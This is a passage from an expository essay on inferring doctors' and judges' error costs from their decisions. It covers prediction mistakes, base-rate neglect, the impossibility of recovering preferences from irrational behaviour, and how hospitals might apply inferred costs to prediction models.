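In *Diagnosing Physician Error*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2023) looked for a similar pattern in how doctors test for heart attacks. They trained an algorithm to predict each patient's probability of a heart attack and found cases where the doctors' testing decisions departed from the predictions. They then used the patients' outcomes to check whether the doctors had made mistakes or had been right to depart from the predictions.

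They found that doctors erred both by testing patients with a predictably low risk, who did not benefit, and by failing to test patients with a predictably high risk.

Either error alone could come from a doctor's costs. Suppose the right threshold for testing is 5%. A doctor who dreads missing a heart attack might have a c of 0.005. She would test patients at 1%, which is wasteful, but she would also test everyone at 20%. A doctor with a c of 0.3 would leave the patients at 20% untested, but she also wouldn't test those at 1%. No c is both at most 0.01 and above 0.2, so no costs would justify testing the patients at 1% but not those at 20%.

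Private information could explain the pattern if the low-risk patients the doctor tested looked unusually ill and the high-risk patients she didn't test looked unusually well. If so, the tested patients would have more heart attacks than the algorithm predicted and the untested patients fewer, so their outcomes can help check this explanation. The tested patients' results are on record, but the untested patients' outcomes are harder to interpret because a heart attack the doctor missed may never be recorded. Rambachan notes that Mullainathan and Obermeyer also used staffing constraints, which make a stress test less likely on some days of the week for reasons unrelated to the patient.

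The argument also requires that a test be worth about as much to one patient as to another. Rambachan notes that medical studies often make this assumption. If many of the high-risk patients were too frail for the treatment that would follow a positive result, a doctor might have good reason not to test them.

A hospital that treated the problem as one of costs might discourage testing. Doctors would then stop testing the patients they believed were least at risk. This would prevent some wasted tests, but the high-risk patients they had already overlooked would remain untested, and more high-risk patients might go untested too.

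### Different costs for different groups

Laidlaw and Russell write that if an observer estimates c separately for insured and uninsured patients and the estimates differ, one might conclude that the doctor is unfair or discriminatory.

This method avoids a common problem with comparing outcomes. Suppose a doctor treats every patient whose risk of illness is at least 10%, insured or not. Her insured patients have a risk of either 5% or 20%, and her uninsured patients have a risk of either 5% or 60%. Of the patients she treats, 20% of the insured and 60% of the uninsured are ill. Comparing these rates would wrongly suggest that she demands much stronger evidence before treating someone without insurance. The rates differ because they are averages that include patients far above her 10% threshold, a problem statisticians call infra-marginality.

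Laidlaw and Russell prove that their estimates can test for a fairness criterion called group calibration. A decision rule meets this criterion if it applies a cut-off to some score and people with the same score are equally likely to need the action, whatever their group. An optimal doctor meets it if her c is the same for every group, but violates it if her c differs between two groups and some patients' risks fall between the two values.

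But a doctor with the same c for everyone can produce the same gap by misjudging risk. Suppose her c is 0.1, and she judges insured patients correctly but believes that uninsured patients' odds of a heart attack are half what they really are. She treats insured patients whose risk is at least 10% and uninsured patients whose risk is at least 18%. An observer would infer that she considers a missed heart attack 9 times as bad as a needless treatment for an insured patient, but 4.5 times as bad for an uninsured one.

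Missing records could have a similar effect even if she never misjudges the evidence she has. Suppose uninsured patients' earlier records arrive too late for her to read, so she can't tell those with a 2% risk from an equal number with a 14% risk. Their average risk is 8%, so she treats none of them. She can identify insured patients with a 14% risk, and she treats them. An observer with the complete files would conclude that her c is at most 0.14 for the insured and above 0.14 for the uninsured.

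In all these cases, uninsured patients get less treatment than insured patients at the same risk, and the doctor's decisions may well be unfair to them. The remedy, though, depends on the cause. Faster access to records would help a doctor who lacks them, but not one who cares less about uninsured patients.

When Rambachan's test allows costs to depend on race, it can't settle the question either. If a judge overestimated every Black defendant's odds of failing to appear by the same factor, she would still rank those defendants correctly, and the observer would see only a lower threshold for Black defendants than for white ones. The excluded traits help the observer detect errors in how the judge compares defendants of the same race, but not an error that affects them all in the same way. Rambachan notes that Martin and Marx had already shown that costs and beliefs can't be separated without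 such traits.

### What passing and failing leave open

A judge can pass the test while making obvious mistakes. Suppose the judge in courthouse 1 had chosen at random which defendants with clean records to detain. Only 10% of those she detained would have failed to appear, the same rate as among those with clean records she released, and she would have done better to detain more of the defendants who had missed a court date. But the observer knows only that the rate among the detained was at most 40%, so can't reject her decisions. A more lenient colleague might have exposed the mistake.

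An expert also passes if her bias leaves the order of cases unchanged, as it did for the doctor who ignored the base rate. The observer then infers the wrong costs.

*Revealed Information* (2024) drops the requirement that beliefs be accurate, and looks for combinations of costs and initial beliefs that fit the decisions, given some information about the case. Suppose a judge detains 28% of defendants and believes that 15% of all defendants would fail to appear. Even if she thought she had detained all of that 15%, she would put the average risk among the defendants she detained at only 0.15/0.28, or 54%, so her c can't be above 0.54. If she believed that 30% would fail to appear, almost any c would fit. The observer can rule out some pairs of beliefs and costs, but can't determine either one without knowing the other.

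A failure may also mean that the observer excluded the wrong traits. Rambachan and Ludwig give the example of family circumstances, which the New York data don't include. Suppose parents of small children are more likely to miss a court date, and a judge considers it worse to detain them. She might knowingly release parents who are riskier than other defendants she detains. The test would count this as a prediction mistake, even though she judged every risk correctly and acted on her values.

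The share of judges who failed also depends on which outcomes are counted. It rose to at least 64% when Rambachan and Ludwig counted new arrests as well as failures to appear. Some of these judges may have been following the city's rules, which told them to disregard the risk of a new arrest. When the researchers allowed judges to give different weights to failures to appear, non-violent crimes and violent crimes, the share who failed was again at least 20%.

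Finally, some of the mistakes may be random. Rambachan calls any violation a systematic prediction mistake, but a judge who knew every defendant's risk and occasionally made the wrong decision by accident could also fail the test. With c = 0.3, she would sometimes accidentally release a defendant with a 60% risk and sometimes detain one with a 5% risk. If she heard enough cases and had a lenient enough colleague, the observer would find that her riskiest released group was riskier than her safest detained group. The violations would be largest at the extremes of risk, and she would seem to underreact to differences between defendants, as the New York judges did. To show that a judge misjudges risk, the observer would also need evidence that she repeatedly makes the same mistake with the same kind of defendant.

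## Does the inferred loss describe what the expert values?

A doctor can pass the bail test and still weigh the two errors differently from what her decisions suggest. Suppose 10% of her patients are ill and she treats everyone whose risk is at least 10%. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) argues that no amount of behaviour can show what such a person wants, because her actions depend on both her goals and how she pursues them. The paper represents how she pursues them as a planner, a procedure that turns goals into actions and includes all her biases. For any goals, some planner would produce the actions the observer sees.

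A single threshold is enough to illustrate this. The doctor treats exactly the same patients in every row of the table.

| How bad she considers a false negative | How she decides |
|---|---|
| 9 times as bad as a false positive (c = 0.1) | She judges risks correctly and minimises her expected loss |
| Equally bad (c = 0.5) | She ignores the base rate |
| 3 times as bad (c = 0.25) | A pull towards 50% distorts her judgements of risk (η = 0.5) |
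| 49 times as bad (c = 0.02) | She adjusts for her costs only 56% as far as she should |
| Any value | She follows a rule to treat from 10%, whatever she thinks of it |
| She welcomes both errors | She always picks the option she likes less |

Every other value of c would fit too, because she starts to treat at a true risk of 10% whenever her estimate of the odds of illness is 9c/(1 − c) times the true odds. This factor is 1 for c = 0.1, 9 for c = 0.5 and 81 for c = 0.9.

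Observing more decisions would not help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows what the person would do in every possible situation. Even observing her at a second hospital would reveal base-rate neglect only if her c is the same at both. If her threshold is higher where more patients are ill, she may instead judge every risk correctly but object more to needless treatment there, because it takes beds from people who are ill.

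The last row of the table looks absurd, and the convention that c lies between 0 and 1 excludes it. The convention assumes that the doctor considers correct decisions better than incorrect ones. Under that assumption, an observer could tell from the records if she always picked the worse option, because she would treat only patients below her c. But the assumption is itself a claim about her values, and the observer did not get it from the records.

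It is also a powerful assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem that if an assistant knows nothing of a person's goals, then whatever it does, its shortfall under some goals would be at least half of the largest possible shortfall. A hospital that knows only that c is between 0 and 1 can do better by using a threshold of 0.5. If risks are evenly spread, this adds at most 0.125 to the expected loss per patient, a quarter of the worst possible excess.

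### Why the simplest explanation doesn't settle it

When two theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair of goals and planner by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both. Running the planner on the goals produces the person's behaviour, so no pair that matches the behaviour can be much simpler than the behaviour itself.

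Three extreme explanations come close to that minimum. In one, the person wants exactly what she does and never errs. In another, she wants nothing and simply behaves this way. In the third, she wants the opposite of what she does and always fails to get it. Each needs only the program for her behaviour and a short addition. A description that most people would find reasonable also has to specify how strong each bias is and when it appears, which probably makes it longer. Armstrong and Mindermann give several arguments that it is longer but present this as a conjecture. They also assume a reasonable programming language, since somebody could design one in which the right description is a single character.

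In the doctor example, a preference for simplicity would favour the first row of the table. That amounts to assuming she is an optimal expert, which gives the wrong c whenever she isn't.

*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, an essay on the same argument, compares the problem with physics, where two theories with identical predictions are equally useful for making predictions. Similarly, an observer who only wants to predict the doctor's decisions doesn't need to know her c. But a hospital that corrects her risk estimates does need to know it, because which patients the hospital treats will depend on whether c is 0.1 or 0.5.

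### Restricting the errors she could make

Laidlaw and Russell accept that an observer cannot recover the loss of an arbitrary suboptimal expert. To get results for imperfect experts, they assume that the expert picks the best rule from a limited class, and this assumption excludes almost every row of the table. The observer therefore needs outside evidence about which facts the expert considered, and a reason to believe that she used them well.

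Decisions can sometimes refute such a restriction. *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition* (Caplin and Dean, 2015) gives a test for whether a pattern of apparent mistakes could come from someone who weighs the cost of information against its benefits. Passing such a test doesn't show that the restriction is true, as we saw with the doctors who read different medical tests but made the same decisions. Dembo, who studies how to measure random slips in people's choices, notes that methods for estimating preferences from noisy data always add assumptions about those preferences.

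If the observer knows the expert's bias, the bias can even help reveal what the expert values. In an example from *Human irrationality*, a rational person moves away from a hole regardless of which of two rewards is larger, so her choice reveals nothing about them. An optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, which shows the observer which one that is.

### Learning the errors where the goal is known

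Another approach is to study the expert's mistakes in a task where what she wants is fairly clear. Kőszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, use bets. Suppose that after six heads in a row, somebody bets on tails even though a bet on heads offers a better chance of winning. It is far more plausible that she wrongly thinks tails is due than that she prefers money that arrives on tails. Once the observer knows this, he can infer her preferences from her other choices. If she then arranges to receive blueberries on tails and huckleberries on heads, she probably prefers blueberries, since she thinks tails is more likely.

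The same method could reveal a doctor's beliefs. The observer picks a number v between 0 and 1 and offers her a choice between two tickets. One pays a dollar with probability 1 − v if the patient is ill, and the other pays a dollar with probability v if he isn't. If she believes the risk of illness is r, the first ticket is better when r(1 − v) > (1 − r)v, or r > v. This is the threshold rule with v in place of c, except that the observer now sets v and infers r.

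The method requires the doctor to value the money equally whether or not the patient is ill. A doctor who hated to profit from a heart attack would bet against one too often, so she would seem to underestimate the risk.

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested a more general version on simulated people who moved around a grid towards rewards. The twelve types of people included short-sighted, overconfident and easily tempted ones, and half of the types also made random errors. A neural network was trained on 7,000 examples with known rewards to learn how each type planned, then used to infer the rewards in 1,000 other examples. Acting on the inferred rewards earned 89.5% of the maximum on average, compared with 79.7% when the inference assumed that everyone was Boltzmann-rational and 67.0% when it assumed that everyone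 was optimal.

However, the network planned imprecisely, and this often lost more than learning the biases gained. For people who planned perfectly, the network earned 86.9%, compared with 98.1% for an exact planning model. The exact model also did better for all five types of biased people without random errors, although it wrongly treated them as optimal. For Boltzmann-rational people, though, the exact model earned less than 9%.

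Shah and colleagues also had the network learn planners and rewards together, without any known rewards. The network earned 86.4% when it started from a planner trained on optimal behaviour, but only 2.6% without that starting point. As the impossibility argument implies, the data alone didn't determine whether people were pursuing a reward or avoiding it.

An observer could try this with the doctor by giving her practice cases with assigned costs. If the costs make the two errors equally bad and she treats patients whose true risk is 10% or higher, she seems to overestimate the odds ninefold. If she uses the same 10% threshold at work, her own c would then be 0.5. This inference assumes that she makes the same mistake in both settings, which Shah and colleagues call a very strong assumption. If the practice cases remind her how rare the disease is, she may judge them correctly and still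 neglect the base rate at work. The inference also assumes that she adopts the assigned costs. People in the dot experiment responded only weakly to theirs, and a doctor told to weigh the errors equally may still dread missing a heart attack.

### Letting the expert say what was a mistake

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs normative assumptions about which goals are plausible and which behaviour is reasonable. People often agree when they judge each other's motives and mistakes, so they must share some of these assumptions.

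One source for them is the expert herself. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) gave people an incentive to report which principles of rational choice they wanted to follow, and then had them choose between lotteries. People whose choices broke a principle they had endorsed could reconsider, and many changed their choices to fit it. The observer could likewise ask the emergency doctor about the patient she discharged at 60%, and she might well call the discharge a mistake.

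A doctor who consistently ignores base rates has no such conflict in her record. The observer would have to explain Bayes' rule and ask whether she still wants to treat patients at 10%. If she says no, her c is probably above 0.1. But Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people's judgements of their own rationality are unstable. In a study by Slovic and Tversky, some participants heard an argument and then changed their minds about which answer was rational. The doctor's reply may therefore depend partly on how well the observer explains the rule.

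Observing how the expert reaches a decision can also help show what she values. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice holds a very strong poker hand, and Bob, who is playing with great confidence, can beat it only with two particular cards. Alice stays in the game either because she wants his money and is relying on the odds, or because she wants to flatter him by losing and takes his confidence to mean he has the cards. Either way she does the same thing, but an observer who could see whether she had calculated the odds or studied Bob's manner would know which motive she had. For a doctor, the nearest equivalent is a log of what she read before deciding, though the observer still has to interpret what that information meant to her.

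### What goes into a flawless doctor's threshold

Now suppose the doctor judges every risk correctly and never slips. In the original example, she assigned 2 units of harm to a needless treatment and 18 to leaving a heart attack untreated, so c was 0.1. Those 18 units might consist of 8 for harm to the patient and 10 for her fear of a lawsuit. If she counted only harm to the patient, c would be 2/(2 + 8) = 0.2, and a false negative would be 4 times as bad as a false positive instead of 9 times. The Michigan doctors who sent most patients with chest pain to the coronary care unit feared lawsuits, so their c would have been a poor guide to what was best for patients.

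A hospital could instead raise her threshold. If its criticism of needless admissions added 4 units to her cost of a false positive, her c would rise from 0.1 to 0.25. If it required her to treat everyone with a risk of 10% or more, her decisions would be evidence about the values of whoever wrote the rule.

She might also defer to her patients, in which case her own view of the two errors would not affect her decisions. Suppose half of them want treatment once their risk reaches 5%, and the other half only once it reaches 30%. She will then treat half of the patients whose risks lie between those figures. An observer with no record of the patients' wishes could describe her decisions with a random threshold and mistake her for an erratic doctor.

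Changes in these pressures can help separate them. If a new law protected doctors from lawsuits and her threshold then rose from 0.1 to 0.2, the observer could attribute 10 of the 18 units to liability, provided her beliefs and other costs stayed the same.

### Revealed and normative preferences

In *How Are Preferences Revealed?*, the economists Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008) distinguish revealed preferences, which would make sense of a person's actions, from normative preferences, which represent her actual interests. They expect the two to differ when people accept a default, face a complex choice, have little experience of a choice's results, respond to marketing or weigh the present against the future.

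Defaults can have a large effect on what people choose. At four companies that Beshears and colleagues discuss, 25–43% of new employees had joined the savings plan after six months when they had to sign up for it. When the companies enrolled people automatically and let them opt out, 86–96% were in the plan. Different views about saving are unlikely to explain such a large gap. Similarly, if a hospital's software selects a treatment in advance and doctors have to cancel it, their low thresholds for treating may reflect the software's design.

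Beshears and colleagues suggest estimating a model of behaviour that includes the likely errors, then stating separately which of its parameters should count as values. An analyst might estimate both a person's attitude to risk and her impatience, but respect only the first when giving advice. Similarly, data can help to estimate the parameters of the threshold formula with φ_b and φ_c, but the observer decides that c represents the doctor's values and that φ_b and φ_c represent her errors.

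Healthcare Economist's *revealed preferences* (2008) also quotes proposals to give more weight to choices that people make after long experience, and to look at groups. If similar people make noisy decisions, their combined behaviour can reflect their preferences even though each person's does not. Combining behaviour works for random slips, but it would not have worked for the primary care practitioners who nearly all overestimated the same risks. Experience also helps little without feedback.

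The economists' definition also needs some adjustment for doctors, because the interests at stake are mainly the patient's. Even a doctor's considered view of the two errors may therefore not be the right basis for a hospital's policy.

### Is preference anything more than consistent choice?

Some economists would object that saying the doctor prefers an option means only that she consistently chooses it. On this view, her c is 0.1 because that number summarises her decisions, and there is no hidden value of 0.5 to discover. In Caltech's *mistakes and rethinking behavioral economics*, Nielsen explains the appeal of this view by saying that it sounds crazy to tell somebody who picks apples that she actually likes oranges more. The view also gives an observer no grounds for calling the doctor's priorities biased just because he dislikes them.

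Kőszegi and Rabin reply that choices can't reveal what is good for people even if everyone is fully rational. Their earlier paper, *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis*, describes a person who always shares when she can. She may enjoy giving, or she may share only to avoid guilt and wish that nobody had given her the option. Her choices are the same in both cases. Kőszegi and Rabin (2008) add the case of somebody who dislikes having less than others but dislikes hurting them even more. Her behaviour will never show that she dislikes having less.

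This matters if a hospital wants to use the doctor's c in an automated system. She may fear a missed heart attack partly because she would be the one who chose to send the patient home. If a protocol made the decision, she might accept a higher threshold. To use her c in the system, the hospital has to assume that it doesn't matter to her who decides.

Kőszegi and Rabin concede that an economist can redescribe any mistake as an unusual preference. Described that way, the doctor who ignores base rates has a c of 0.1 at one hospital, 0.5 at another and 0.01 at a third. These numbers fit her decisions but don't predict what she will do at a fourth hospital. The theory that she has a c of 0.5 and ignores base rates predicts that her threshold there will equal the share of patients who are ill. This is a good reason to prefer the second theory, though her values may really change from place to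 place.

Treating preference as only consistent choice is adequate for predicting a doctor's decisions in a familiar caseload, but it gives no guidance on what to do when she learns that her estimates were wrong and wants to change her decisions.

### Copying her decisions or reusing her costs

A hospital that wants to automate the doctor's decisions could train a program to imitate her, or it could infer her c and apply it to better estimates of risk. The second approach can correct her mistakes only if they haven't distorted the inferred c.

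The doctor with c = 0.4 looks at only one of two signs, so applying her true c to accurate risks would improve on her decisions. But an observer who assumed that she used both signs would infer a c between 0.02 and 0.2. If the hospital used any threshold in that range, it would treat everyone who has at least one sign. Its expected loss would then be 0.087 per patient, which is worse than the 0.080 it would get from a program that copied her decisions.

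The problem is harder to notice with the doctor who ignores base rates. Where 10% of patients are ill, the observer infers c = 0.1, and a hospital that applies this to accurate risks treats exactly the patients she would have treated. The hospital repeats her mistake but describes it as her values. Now consider a second place, where risks are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so that half of patients are ill. Her own rule, to treat whenever the evidence favours illness, is optimal there for somebody with c = 0.5, and copying it gives the lowest possible expected loss, 0.125. Applying the inferred c of 0.1 gives 0.205, or 64% more.

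Random slips are easier to deal with. A program that predicts a doctor's most common decision for each type of patient leaves them out, and so does a well-estimated c. But neither approach removes the effect of fear of lawsuits on the threshold, even for a doctor who makes no mistakes.

### Applying the costs after prediction

A hospital that has settled on a c can use it to penalise one error more than the other when training a prediction model, or can train the model to estimate risk without regard to costs and use c as the threshold afterwards. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, shows that the two methods can lead to the same decisions with unlimited data and computing power. In practice, both are limited, and including the costs in training can affect which differences between patients the model learns.

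Suppose a model trained without costs assigns half of the patients a probability of 5% and the other half 25%. With c = 0.2, the hospital treats the second half, and the expected loss is 0.095 per patient. If training with costs made the model worse at telling the groups apart, so that it assigned them 12% and 18%, the hospital would treat nobody, and the expected loss would rise to 0.12. Changing the threshold later could not restore the lost information.

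Gans proves that under certain conditions, applying the costs after training is at least as good as building them into training, for every set of costs. The main condition is that building in the costs makes fine distinctions less valuable to the training process. For a common weighted loss, this condition holds only if neither error has a larger weight than in the unweighted version.

The result also assumes that people use the probabilities properly. Gans cites a study in which radiologists received well-calibrated probabilities from an AI system and often overrode its confident predictions with their own less accurate judgements. If probabilities are too hard to use, a model with the error costs built in can be better. A simple recommendation based on the probability and the threshold might help as much without making the predictions worse.

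This separation is especially useful for inferred costs because they may turn out to be wrong. If the hospital later discovers that the doctor ignored base rates, it can change the threshold from 0.1 to 0.5 without training a new model. Gans argues that training language models on human feedback builds preferences into the models, and can amplify any difference between the learned reward and the quality people want.

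### Costs from disagreement

So far, one value of c has applied to every case of a given type. Kang and Mussmann (2026), in *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation*, estimate a separate cost for each case from how far people disagree about it. If several annotators vote yes or no, the cost of going against the majority is the size of

ln[(yes votes + 1)/(no votes + 1)].

With ten annotators, an error on a unanimous case has a cost of 2.40, about seven times the 0.34 for an error on a 6–4 split. On a collection of 1.8 million online comments, a program that detected toxic comments was wrong in 5.3% of cases, but these accounted for only 1.8% of the total cost because most were comments that had divided the annotators. Using the costs in training did not consistently help.

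The Boltzmann model can justify this measure. If annotators share the same c and β, the log-odds of a yes vote are proportional to how much a wrong decision increases the expected loss, so a divided vote means that the decision matters little.

With other kinds of error, the method treats noise as evidence of what the expert values. If annotators flip 10% of their decisions regardless of the stakes, the typical vote is 9–1 both for a patient just above the threshold and for one who is certainly ill. The method then assigns the same cost to an error in either case, although a mistake about the first patient does almost no harm.

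Disagreement about values causes a different problem. Suppose three doctors with thresholds of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6 vote on a patient at 0.4. Two vote to treat and one votes against, so the case gets a low cost. Yet each doctor thinks the wrong decision would add a substantial amount, 0.2 or 0.3, to the expected loss.

Shared bias is harder to detect because it produces agreement. Ten of the American practitioners would typically vote 7–3 to give antibiotics to the patient with bacteria in the urine but no symptoms, although an infection was very unlikely. The method would count withholding the antibiotics as an error and assign it twice the loss of an error on a 6–4 split.

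Kang and Mussmann warn that unanimous agreement could reflect systematic bias, and that cases might look ambiguous because the annotators don't understand the people affected. Assigning a low cost to errors in those cases would excuse poor performance for the same people. They recommend using a diverse group of annotators and checking whether the costs differ between groups. When outside costs such as legal liability are known, they suggest adding them to the costs from votes or using them instead. For a doctor's decisions, that would require the hospital to state openly how much weight it gives to lawsuits.
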